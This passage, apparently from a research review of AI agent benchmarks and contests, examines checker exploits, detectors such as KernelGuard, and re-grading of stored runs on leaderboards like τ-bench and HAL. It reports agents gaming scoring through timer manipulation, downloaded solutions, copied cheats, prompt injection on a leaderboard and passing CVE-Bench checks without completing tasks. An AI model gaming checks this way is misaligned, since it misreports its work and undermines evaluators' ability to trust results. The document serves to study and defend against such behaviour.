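It is also unclear whether the organisers regraded older entries. They could have, because the platform keeps each agent's successive personal bests. Without regrading, an entry that had rounded to a false zero would be impossible to beat. The platform does not store rejected or lower-scoring submissions, so researchers can't count how many near misses each checker turned away.

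Even 80 digits can't exactly represent the coordinates in the later arrangement of 604 spheres, because they involve the square root of 2. A decimal checker can confirm that any overlap between the spheres is tiny, but showing that they don't overlap at all requires algebra.

### KernelBot and KernelGuard

KernelBot hosts contests in which people and coding agents compete to write the fastest correct kernel (a program for graphics processors). Its evaluation code is public, and according to *KernelBot*, the organisers publish all submissions when a contest ends. The prizes can be large. AMD's *New GPU MODE Virtual Hackathon* (2026) announced a contest in March with a total prize pool of $1.1 million, run with the programming community GPU MODE.

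Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, found that entrants were getting past the checker in several ways. Some manipulated the timer, and some entries had scores that the hardware could not physically reach. The team responded with KernelGuard, which adds three layers of defence:

- Fixed rules, based on experts' knowledge, search each submission's code for known tricks.
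- A physical limit flags running times that are too short for the hardware, like the test that the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends for KernelBench. The limit is conservative, to avoid flagging honest work.
- A language model with access to tools looks for cheating that the other layers may have missed. When it is highly confident, the team turns its finding into a new fixed rule, which costs much less to run.

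Three AMD contests received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Before the organisers added KernelGuard, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45%) were hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37%) afterwards. At the earlier rate, about 1,400 of the later submissions would have been hacks.

Chance can't plausibly explain such a large fall. But the figures count detected hacks, so part of the fall could be a re-scoring effect if the researchers labelled submissions differently in each period. A change of definition can't explain the fall if they used the same final version of the detector for both.

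Even with a consistent detector, entrants who learned what KernelGuard blocked may have developed hacks that it did not recognise, and those would count as clean. If all the earlier hacks were detected, undetected hacks in about 3% of the later "clean" submissions would cancel the whole improvement. Experts could test this by reading a random sample of those later submissions. If they found no hacks in 300, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of them were hacks.

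Detectors can also flag legitimate work as cheating. Johnson's *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish* describes a different kernel challenge in which a language-model judge did this. In KernelGuard's design, such a mistake could become a fixed rule and affect every later entrant, which is a good reason for people to review new rules before using them.

Counting submissions instead of entrants can also mislead, because an automated agent can submit the same idea thousands of times. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent submitted 3,000 of the earlier hacks and then left. Without its submissions, the earlier hack rate would have been 1.4%, so much of the apparent improvement would come from that agent leaving. Separate figures for entrants and distinct programs would show whether this had happened.

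The contests were also at a later stage when KernelGuard was introduced. Some entrants may have dropped out and others joined, and those who remained may have been refining entries that already worked. AMD set April 6 as the deadline for registering to win prizes, so the mix of entrants may have changed around then. To isolate KernelGuard's effect, the organisers could have introduced it at different times in the three contests, in a random order, and checked whether hacking fell each time.

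Rates from other benchmarks are a poor guide to whether 3.45% is high. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), another kernel benchmark, flagged and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The most common offence was calculating with less precise numbers than the task required, which accounted for 259 of them. Without that category, the rate would be about 8%. The submissions also came from agents that the researchers ran, not from an open contest.

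An earlier problem arose midway through a KernelBot contest for Nvidia hardware, when timings on the organisers' own machines became unreliable. The organisers opened a second leaderboard on a cloud service and kept the first. KernelBot's published data include both, with a note that the second is more trustworthy. Because the scores are not mixed in one ranking, anyone using the data can tell which system produced each one.

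### Parameter Golf

In OpenAI's Parameter Golf, entrants trained a small language model to predict unseen web text as accurately as possible. They had to fit the model and its training code into 16 megabytes and finish training within ten minutes on eight graphics processors. The score was in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits needed to store each byte of the text using the model's predictions. Lower was better, and the organisers' simple baseline scored 1.22.

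OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that the contest received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants in eight weeks, and that most participants mentioned using coding agents. Entrants submitted their work as pull requests, public proposals to add code to a shared repository, so anyone could read and copy an entry as soon as it appeared.

Many disputes concerned what a model could do with the test text while being scored on it. A model could learn from text it had already predicted, but could not use a passage to improve its prediction of that same passage, because it would have seen the answer. OpenAI highlighted a valid entry that scored each passage before adapting to it.

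This line was harder to apply than to state. In a pull request from March 24, Sarimsaljook (2026) defended an entry that went through the text several times and kept the most accurate prediction for each part, arguing that each pass obeyed the rules on its own. Another participant replied that nobody can choose between predictions after learning how good each one was. The objection is sound, because a forecaster who made five predictions and counted only the best would look far more accurate than they were.

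Three days later, OpenAI's *Pull requests* (2026), the contest's public list of submissions, included entries with claimed scores of 0.0881 and 0.00000035. At the lower score, a gigabyte of text would shrink to about 44 bytes, which is impossible for ordinary unseen text. Both entries used n-grams, short sequences of text whose frequencies can help a model predict what comes next.

In *Return to the Competition*, Maio, an independent consultant who competed with the help of AI agents, reports reaching 0.9642 with an n-gram cache just before the organisers banned such caches. The ban also applied to existing entries, so that entry was at risk of disqualification. Maio's best safe result was then an earlier entry at 1.1229.

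### From one disputed method to another

In early April, Maio adopted a method called SLOT, which adjusts a small set of extra parameters for each stretch of test text. Other entrants had already published versions of it. Within days, Maio submitted an entry that scored 0.7406, well below the banned one. Another competitor built on Maio's code and reached 0.7271.

SLOT soon faced a similar objection, because it adjusted the parameters using the same text that it then scored. Someone had already shown this by changing one piece of the text, which altered predictions at other positions that should not have depended on it. Maio then tried a version that learned only from text already scored, and reports that it lost about 95% of the benefit. In the published scores, the compliant version appears to have made the result slightly worse, at 1.1775 with it and 1.1602 without it.

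The ban may have pushed effort from one disputed method to another, but this account does not prove that it did. Maio had run out of money before the ban and returned only after receiving free computing time on April 2. SLOT was already spreading among other entrants, and Maio might have adopted it even if n-gram caches had remained legal.

The difference in potential gains explains why disputed methods were so attractive. Maio reports an improvement of 0.366 from the original SLOT and of about 0.003 from an accepted compression technique. An entrant who avoided disputed methods would have fallen far behind until the organisers ruled.

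The test used against SLOT suggests a better rule, which is that predictions must not depend on text the model has yet to score. This covers every method of using the answers to make predictions, whereas a ban on n-gram caches leaves entrants free to look for other methods. Organisers can also test it automatically by altering the later text and checking whether any earlier prediction changes. They would still need to rule separately on tricks such as choosing the best of several predictions afterwards.

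### Withdrawn entries and automated triage

Participants handled many disputes in public. The instruction in the contest's guide, *What exactly counts toward the 16MB artifact size?*, was to raise objections on the disputed entry's pull request. This kept the argument next to the code but left the entry visible while the argument continued. In Vaid's experiments, agents often copied a cheat from a shared record even when it was not labelled as accepted by the checker.

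Some entrants withdrew work without waiting for a decision. In April, one closed a submission because the rule was unclear, then reopened it when someone else entered a similar method, promising to close it again if the organisers ruled against it. The unclear rule therefore put the more cautious competitor at a disadvantage.

Violations are harder to count when entrants withdraw their own submissions. Maine's *Parameter Golf* tabulates 456 submissions and describes the closed ones as flagged by organisers, often for illegal training on the test text. But entrants closed some of these themselves, so the number of closed submissions is not the number that the organisers rejected.

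OpenAI confirms that when an entry outside the guidelines scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied the idea and developed it further. At times the organisers received hundreds of submissions a day, too many to inspect by hand. They built a bot based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to monitor new submissions and flag some for human review. Participants also made tools to help one another check entries against the rules.

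The bot changed how the rules were enforced but not how scores were calculated. People still made the decisions, and OpenAI says it independently reproduced every entry on the main leaderboard. These checks protected the official ranking better than the shared record. Maio writes that on March 27 the official leaderboard had not been updated for eight days, so entrants looking for the current best methods had to read unreviewed pull requests. Labelling these as unreviewed would have been an easy precaution, although Vaid's results suggest it would not have stopped all copying.

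OpenAI does not report how many invalid entries were submitted before and after the bot came into use, or how many the bot missed. The rate of flagged entries alone would not show whether entrants' behaviour changed, because a more thorough bot will find more violations even if entrants behave better.

### Terminal-Bench's new enforcement

The log requirement and judge model described earlier also changed how Terminal-Bench enforces the rules on its public leaderboard. This evidence comes from a single-agent benchmark, although developers compete for places in the same ranking.

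The Terminal-Bench team treated old entries differently depending on whether the agent or its developer was responsible for the problem. An agent called ForgeCode had downloaded solutions from the internet in several trials and put them in its own instruction file. The team set those trials' scores to zero but did not report removing the whole entry. Another submission, Pilot, had included the benchmark's tests in the agent's setup, which its developer called an accident. The team removed that entry and invited the developer to resubmit.

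Setting a few affected trials to zero keeps the evidence from the agent's honest work, provided the judge has found them all. This would make less sense when the developer has given the agent the tests, because the tests could have influenced any of its answers.

Under the new rules, developers who do not want to reveal how their agents work may stop submitting, which would change the leaderboard even if no agent behaved differently. The team also requires logs only for passing trials, so it will probably see few failed attempts to cheat, and a fall in exploits would not show that agents had stopped trying.

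Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The team also planned to publish the judge so that developers could check their work before submitting it. This should prevent some honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could use the judge to test exploits and keep only those it misses.

### Public and hidden checkers

Bianchi and colleagues argue that checkers must be public because agents optimise aggressively against the score. Publishing a checker lets anyone reproduce a result and lets entrants find errors the organisers missed. The case for keeping it private is that hidden rules are harder for agents to exploit.

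Whether to publish a checker's code depends largely on whether passing the checker is enough to make a result valid. In the kissing-number problem, any arrangement without overlaps is a solution, however an agent found it, so keeping a correct checker secret would bring little benefit. A kernel checker, however, can only test a program on some inputs and measure how long it takes. A program can therefore pass without being a fast, general solution, and public checker code may help an agent write such a program. In July 2026, for example, an AI agent called Twinkle briefly led a GPU MODE leaderboard with an invalid entry after studying how the contest measured time, as it recounts in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*.

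Some mathematical checkers are also incomplete. For EinsteinArena's prime-number problem, a submitted function must stay below a limit across a wide range, but the checker tests only 10 million random points. A function that breaks the limit at one point in 10 million has about a 37% chance of passing. An agent that could submit it three times would have a 75% chance of at least one pass. The organisers could reduce this risk by testing leading entries on many more points while keeping the method public.

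Public code also lets outsiders repair a checker and lets others examine the repair before the organisers adopt it. In February 2026, nataliakokoromyti's *Fix batch-and-skip benchmark exploit via per-call timing* proposed a way to stop kernels from receiving credit for work they had not done in the timed period. Another contributor tested an early version on a kernel that did not use the exploit, and its measured time rose from about 23 microseconds to 266. Most of the new figure was measurement overhead, so the repair could have hidden real differences between fast programs. The contributor suggested a lighter check that added about 14% to the measured time. In a private process, the organisers might have noticed this problem only after the ranking changed.

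Public scores also help people spot problems, even when the checker is hidden. On the contest site AIcrowd, the user tereka saw a first-place entry with perfect accuracy and asked, in *Is there any leaked in public leaderboard?*, whether test data had leaked. An organiser replied that the high scores came from prompt injection, which means putting instructions for a language model in the material it reads. The organisers were considering clearer rules and technical fixes, and reserved the right to disqualify such entries.

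Hidden tests are not a complete defence against cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy, and compared hidden tests with a language-model judge. The judge detected clear cases of cheating very well, and the hidden tests added little. Agents can also infer hidden information from repeated scores, as in EdgeBench.

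Secrecy also harms honest entrants, who may not know what to change or how to appeal if a hidden rule rejects a legitimate program. Other researchers can't tell whether the rule favours one style of programming, as the faulty KernelBench repair did when it rejected most of Claude's honest programs. An appeals process and an independent auditor with access to the rules would reduce these problems, although both take time during a fast-moving contest.

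*CANN Bench* (2026) is a kernel benchmark for Huawei's Ascend processors. It publishes its principles, for instance that the submitted kernel must do the work being measured, but not the details that trigger its detectors. This lets honest entrants know what is forbidden without making it easy for cheats to practise evading the detectors.

KernelGuard's developers have released at least part of their system, the rule-based detector, as a free software package. It has a default setting and a stricter one for review, and coding agents can call it directly as a tool. Honest entrants can use it to avoid false alarms, but an agent could also rewrite a hack until the detector stopped flagging it. The other defences then become more important, especially the judge if entrants can't run the same version themselves.

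Organisers could also make the scoring method public from the start, use fresh test inputs for each evaluation and release all submissions only at the end, as KernelBot does. Entrants would then have less opportunity to copy one another's exploits during the contest, and researchers could still audit the results later. But good ideas would also spread more slowly. The record on EinsteinArena depended on agents improving one another's published solutions, so withholding submissions until the end would have made that contest much less productive.

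Organisers can number and date each version of the checker, whichever parts they publish, and record which version graded each entry. For the kissing-number problem, these records would have shown whether agents turned to exact solutions before or after the checker changed. Keeping a copy of every version would also let organisers regrade old entries.

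## Re-scoring the same runs under a different rule

Researchers can apply a new scoring rule to finished runs. The agents' behaviour in those runs is fixed, so any difference between the old and new scores comes from the change of rule. Contests and tournaments rarely isolate that effect, because the rule, the entrants and their behaviour tend to change together.

Most of the evidence comes from leaderboards where agents mostly work alone or talk to a simulated customer, without interacting with each other. This makes re-grading simpler than in a game, but the results can't show how the effects of a rule change would spread between agents.

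### An agent that often went ungraded

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* introduced HAL, a public leaderboard that runs agents on nine benchmarks with shared software. Its developers wanted to eliminate common programming errors from agent testing. In one benchmark, τ-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer.

HAL tested nine models on τ-bench Airline with two scaffolds: Tool-Calling, which is specific to the benchmark, and Generalist, which can attempt any kind of task. On the 41 of 50 tasks that involve the airline's database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling overall, and lower with eight of the nine models. A reader could have concluded that general-purpose agents are less accurate.

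Liu traced the gap to the grading. τ-bench grades a conversation only when the agent calls a closing tool, such as a transfer to a human employee, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. Generalist tended to send one last message and exit. If it had not transferred the customer, there was usually no stop signal, so the checker never ran and HAL stored the result as a failure. The checker graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's.

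Liu replayed the agents' stored actions and applied τ-bench's own rule to the ungraded conversations. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 while Tool-Calling's barely changed, so the two agents, which had been 13 points apart, tied. Liu did not run the agents again, so the whole change comes from re-scoring.

Most of the increase came from tasks in which the agent only had to look something up. τ-bench passes these if the database is unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass, and this part of the increase is weak evidence of skill. Tool-Calling had received credit under the same rule, however. On tasks that required a change to the database, Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.28 to 0.33. In all 23 of the ungraded conversations that now passed on these tasks, the agent had made the required change itself, but HAL had recorded a failure.

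Despite the tie, results also differed between models. When every conversation was graded, Generalist still trailed with seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, though each model's result is based on only 40 to 82 conversations. Among the 27 runs that used either scaffold, the new grades reversed the order of 48 of the 351 pairs.

Liu found two more errors in HAL's data, one of them in the reported costs. The logging software recorded some model calls twice, once as a wrapper and once as the call inside it, and the cost calculation added both. Reported token use was exactly twice the true figure in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Because the doubling was uneven, it made some agents look unusually expensive for their accuracy.

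The remaining error affects anyone who re-scores the runs. τ-bench's checker carries out the reference solution in the agent's own environment to work out what the database should contain. This adds the solution's actions to the list of actions the agent took. Liu found the checker's actions in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list contained the complete reference solution. A researcher who applied a new rule to these lists would be grading the checker's actions as well as the agent's.

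Liu made a related mistake in an earlier version of the audit by searching for the checker's actions only at the end of each record. That version therefore counted 73 graded conversations as ungraded. Liu later published a correction.

### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, includes a command that re-grades stored conversations under newer code. Its purpose is to keep old and new results comparable. Liu applied four versions of the software to public files, varying the checker and the task data separately.

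| Domain | What changed | Effect on stored runs | What users were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | Repairs to the checker | 4 of 136 pairwise orderings reversed | Scores before and after the repair are not comparable |
| Airline | New criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | 77 of 800 results flipped | A list of task fixes, with no warning about comparability |
| Telecom | Nothing intended; the command misread four files | Scores fell by 59 to 82 points | Warnings about single calls, but no error |

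The banking repair reordered the leaderboard because the 17 submissions gained by different amounts. Gemini 3 Flash moved from ninth place to a tie for fifth. All of the movement came from the checker's code rather than the task data. The repair could do little except turn failures into passes, and Liu found no pass that became a failure.

In the airline domain, results flipped in both directions, which changed models' scores by between −7 and +2.5 points. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. The database and the airline's policy had stayed the same, so a user comparing a re-graded file with an older one would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

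The telecom scores fell because of a fault in the re-grading command. Some telecom runs use a solo mode, in which the agent also operates the tools that normally belong to the customer. The command detected this mode by checking for one agent name. Four files came from a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools. Every call to those tools failed, but the command still graded the final state, which was now wrong. One score dropped from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its recorded score, which is good evidence that the name check was the cause.

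When stored runs are re-graded, a difference in scores can't come from changes in the agents' behaviour, but it can come from errors in the re-grading. Running the original checker on the stored files first helps catch such errors, because it should reproduce the published scores. Liu ran this kind of check for Claude Opus 4.5 on the banking tasks and obtained the official score of 24.74%.

### The maintainers' response and Liu's proposed checks

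Liu reported the HAL errors on September 3, 2026. On October 7 a maintainer replied that the team had reproduced all three and added notes to the leaderboard. According to the notes, Generalist's scores are a lower bound and not directly comparable with Tool-Calling's, some costs are too high, and users should remove the reference actions from the records.

The published scores and costs did not change. By November 3, the maintainers of τ²-bench had not replied to Liu's report, and a volunteer's fix for the name check was still waiting for approval.

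A note on a web page can't reach people who have already downloaded the data or copied a score into a paper. Liu therefore proposes putting a machine-readable list of known errors inside the dataset, and four other checks:

- Report the share of runs that the checker graded, and count the rest separately. A result of "accuracy 0.30, graded 51%" would have warned readers about Generalist.
- Count the cost of each model response once, and publish the ratio between the logged total and this figure. A ratio of exactly 2 would reveal the double counting.
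- Label every recorded action with its source: the agent, the simulated user or the checker.
- Attach the checker and task versions to every score, publish the changes that each re-grade makes, and stop a re-grade if too many replayed calls give a different result.

These checks take little effort, and each would have exposed at least one of the errors. But Liu designed them around errors that were already known, so they may miss other kinds. The audit also covered only two leaderboards, so it cannot show how common such problems are.

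Some evidence suggests that similar gaps could go unnoticed elsewhere. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents. None reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs beside the main score. In 31 of the 51 cases assessed, the software dropped failures without a visible count.

### Different rules for the same work

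Two checkers can also give different results when both work as intended. Masters and colleagues took public collections of agents' work and scored each collection under at least two existing rules.

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Largest difference in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | Different scoring programs | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | Different ways to extract the answer | 1.0 |
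| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed text-matching rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service) | Final database or the agent's tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Beating the median entry or winning a gold medal | 20.9 |

The τ-bench difference arises because an agent can reach the right result through different sequences of tool calls. A rule that checks the final database accepts any of them, while one that compares the calls with a reference solution may reject an unusual sequence. Switching between these rules reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

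On MLE-Bench, the same submissions scored 34.2% when success meant beating the median entry and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. Changing the success criterion redefines the task, so neither score is a correction of the other.

Scorers must also choose how to treat missing submissions. On SWE-bench Verified, one GPT-4o agent submitted nothing for 50 of 500 tasks, and another submitted nothing for 4. The gap between them was 15.6 points when missing submissions counted as failures and 13.3 when only submitted work counted. The first rule suits a user who needs every task done, while the second better measures the quality of the work each agent submitted.

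Masters and colleagues argue that scores become more sensitive to the choice of scoring rule as tasks become more complex. Their results fit this, but the rule changes they compare differ in size, since two ways of extracting a multiple-choice answer are much more alike than a median and a gold medal. Masters and colleagues also selected benchmarks that already had competing rules, so the table does not show how much a typical rule change would matter.

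*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a more uniform comparison. It collects 923,158 records from 30 benchmarks and re-scores the same runs in different ways for the three benchmarks that apply several checks to each task.

| Benchmark | Agents | Success if every check must pass | Average share of checks passed | Success if half must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab (legal work) | 5 | 0.17% | 29.27% | 30.28% |
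| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 98.5% |

HarveyAI-Lab has the widest gap partly because it applies about 60 checks to each task. An agent that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all 60 on fewer than 5% of tasks. A strict rule may still be right for legal work, where one error can make a document unusable. But it hides partial success, since 8.2% of runs failed despite passing at least 80% of their checks.

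The agents' ranking changed much less than their scores. Krsteski and colleagues ranked the agents under the strict rule and again by the average share of checks they passed. The correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.975 on HarveyAI-Lab, 0.986 on TheAgentCompany and 1.000 on τ²-bench.

The HarveyAI-Lab correlation of 0.975 is weaker evidence of a stable ranking than it looks. With five agents, that value results if the strict rule ties two of them and leaves the rest in the same order. The collection has about 222,000 records for this benchmark, at roughly 61 per run, so a success rate of 0.17% means only about six successful runs among all five agents. One more success could have changed the order. Krsteski and colleagues warn that their correlations describe only the runs they observed.

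### Why orderings can be stable and still contain reversals

A rule change can leave the rank correlation close to 1 and still matter to anyone choosing between two closely ranked agents, because the correlation covers all pairs of agents and most pairs are far apart. The banking re-grade of τ²-bench reversed only 3% of pairs, so its order was also broadly stable by this measure, but one model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

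The effect of re-scoring on the ranking depends more on how evenly it changes the agents' scores than on the size of the average change. The strict rule on HarveyAI-Lab lowered every agent's score, so it changed the order very little. HAL's missing grades mainly affected one scaffold, and correcting them reversed the order of 14% of pairs. To find out whether a new rule changes the ranking, an organiser can compare its effect on each agent's score.

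Some ranking reversals are only noise. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) compared the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified under its original tests and a stronger set. The stronger tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's previously accepted solutions. They also reversed the order of 8 of the 18 pairs of agents that were next to each other in the ranking and had different original scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many pairs.

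These reversals are therefore poor evidence that the stronger tests found the true order of neighbouring agents. The stronger tests were still useful for identifying a leading group, because they reduced the number of agents statistically tied for first from 23 to five. Publishing such groups would be safer than publishing exact ranks.

Scores can also change when the same checker judges the same work twice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerate Bench*, tested this on a benchmark in which agents make scientific programs run faster. They took 173 finished programs written by two agents and ran the same checker on them two more times. An agent's overall score typically changed by about 1.5 points between the two runs, because of small timing differences and because ten programs passed one run and failed the other. On many tasks the checker draws new test inputs each time, so a program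 whose error is close to the permitted limit can pass with one set and fail with another.

Organisers who use a checker of this kind should re-grade stored work several times under both the old rule and the new one. Otherwise they could mistake ordinary variation in the grades for an effect of the rule change.

A new rule can also remove distinctions that the old one made. Dong and colleagues re-scored runs from ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests with detailed numerical scores. The official scores separated the top ten models into three groups. When they recorded only whether each run reached the median human's score, all ten models fell into one group. Raising the threshold to the contest winner's score separated the newest models again but gave 89% of earlier models zero on every task.

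### Continuous repair or a frozen checker

Some organisers repair a benchmark whenever they find a problem. Sierra, which maintains τ-bench, calls it a "living framework". CVE-Bench's developers also say they will keep fixing errors and adding tasks to their test of cyberattack skills. These changes make new results more accurate, but agents on the same leaderboard may have faced different rules.

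*Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) took the opposite approach in three contests. Agents write programs that solve problems in quantum computing, for example by finding a circuit with fewer operations. They can build on the code and notes of earlier entries, so the contests are closer to a multi-agent benchmark than the leaderboards above are.

Before any agent enters, the organisers test each checker. It must agree with a known solution, reject deliberately broken ones and, where possible, reproduce published results. These tests exposed errors in the first versions of two checkers. One would have accepted circuits that left out a required step and had only half the proper cost.

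The organisers then freeze the checker and store its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, with each score. If the checker later changes, all stored scores become invalid and the organisers must rescore every entry, so all scores on the leaderboard come from the same checker.

Tests run before a contest can miss errors like EinsteinArena's rounding problem, which only nearly perfect entries exposed. A frozen checker can therefore still be wrong, and its hash shows only which checker produced a score.

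Complete rescoring is practical in the quantum contests because a computer can check the submitted programs exactly and quickly, and there were only 19 verified submissions. Rescoring a benchmark with thousands of long runs would take much more work, and it might be impossible if the tasks depended on a website that had since changed.

Rescoring also can't undo the influence of a flawed entry on later agents, whose programs would still reflect what the old checker rewarded.

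Organisers can combine the two approaches by keeping the checker fixed within each version and repairing it only between versions. They then have to decide which old results they can re-grade and which agents they need to run again.

### When re-grading is not enough

CVE-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents attack copies of real web applications, contains both kinds of change. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, describes two checks that agents had learned to pass without completing the attack.

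In three tasks, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. The old checker tested only whether the server was contacted, so some agents passed by contacting it directly. The new version blocks all traffic that does not come from the application. Success rates fell by up to 10% after this change.

In nine other tasks, the agent had to use a delayed database command to extract data. The old checker searched the database log for the command, so an agent could pass by placing the command where it would never run. The new checker requires data from a specific column, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

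Stored runs could help measure the first change. If the logs contain the source of each request, an organiser can find the agents that contacted the server directly. But those agents might have carried out the real attack if the shortcut had failed, and the organiser would need a new run to find out.

The second change makes re-grading even less informative. An agent with a working attack had no reason to retrieve a column that the old checker did not require, so its stored run would fail the new check even if the agent could easily have retrieved the column. Version 2.0 also changed time limits and the settings of several applications. Zhu and colleagues report the drops in success but do not separate the effect of re-scoring from the effect of changes in behaviour.

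Accelerate Bench changed even more between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Liu and colleagues kept the reward formula but rewrote the instructions for all 32 tasks, repaired the checkers and moved to a different computing platform. Some models also ran with different settings or harnesses. Kimi K3 scored 19.0% on version 1.0 and 42.5% on version 1.1, but we can't tell from those two scores how much of the rise came from each change.

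For this reason, Liu and colleagues never combine scores from the two versions. Similarly, τ²-bench has shown results from versions 1.x and 2.0 on separate tabs since its 2.0 release, with a warning not to compare them. This prevents misleading comparisons but doesn't provide a valid way to compare results across versions.

Comparing old and new scores side by side is more useful. τ²-bench published both sets of scores for its banking repair. Terminal-Bench 2.1 reported the accuracy of representative agents under both 2.0 and 2.1, and most agents' scores improved, by up to 12.1%. Because the revision also changed instructions and resource limits, these differences may include changes in the agents' behaviour.

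### What organisers need to keep

Organisers need to keep every version of the checker, together with its task data and supporting software. Without the old version, nobody can reproduce an old score or confirm that a re-grade works. Organisers also need to record the settings. Accelerate Bench stores each score with the task version, the checker version, the submitted program and the computing conditions. Someone could therefore run a program from version 1.0 through the version 1.1 checker on the same machine and measure the effect of the repairs.

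Re-scoring also requires the full record of each run. The final answer may be enough to re-score a multiple-choice test, but a new rule for agents may depend on their actions and the environment's responses. Masters and colleagues propose a standard package, called a rollout card, that contains the full record of a run, including failures. It also contains the rule behind each published score and a list of the information each rule did not use. If privacy or licensing prevents publication of the full record, the card lists what is missing.

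Researchers can also use full records to study questions outside the original benchmark's scope. Masters and colleagues re-analysed MAESTRO, a public collection of runs by multi-agent systems. Failed runs used a median of 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for successful ones. Difficult tasks may lead to both failure and higher token use, so this difference does not show that extra coordination caused the failures. The researchers found the pattern without running any agents again, but they could not have found it from a record of passes and failures alone.

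Organisers should publish every agent's scores on the same runs under both rules. An average change can hide reversals, and readers cannot detect them from separate leaderboards.

If a revision adds tasks, the old runs contain no attempts at them to score. Rerunning every old agent may be too expensive, but rerunning a few can be enough to link the versions. Dong and colleagues tested this by dividing ALE-Bench into an older half and a harder, newer half. Running three reference agents on both halves linked them almost as accurately as rerunning every older model, with a difference of 1 to 3 points. The method depends on the reference agents still being available and behaving as before.

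### Specification drift

A benchmark's name can come to cover different tests, as happened with τ-bench. The original measured how well agents used tools and followed a company's policy in text conversations. Barres, a developer of τ²-bench, dates its release to June 2025 and the release of τ³-Bench to March 2026. τ³-Bench added knowledge retrieval, spoken conversations and fixes contributed by users.

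The new domains are a weak example of specification drift because their developers announced them and readers can tell a voice test from an airline test. τ²-bench also changed the success criteria for 14 of the airline domain's 50 tasks, and these changes are easier to miss because the domain kept its name.

HAL made its own changes to the original airline benchmark. In December 2025 it removed the results of a third scaffold whose examples contained test questions, according to the changelog in *TAU-bench Airline*. It also uses a curated subset of the tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, for its main results and keeps the original 50 tasks available for comparison. An "airline score" could therefore come from at least three sets of tasks or criteria.

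Most of these revisions seem to have brought the scores closer to the benchmark's original purpose, so they do not show that τ-bench has drifted from it. But they make it harder to follow progress over time. Dong and colleagues examined 57 reports that AI companies published with their leading models. Only about a third of the agent results in a report used the same benchmark, version, tasks and harness as the company's previous report.

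A more direct test for drift would be to grade one fixed set of runs with every version of the checker and see whether small changes had added up to a large one. Experts could then read the runs whose results flipped and judge whether the latest version still rewards the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Liu's comparison of four versions of τ²-bench comes close, but it covers only part of the benchmark's history and includes no expert review.
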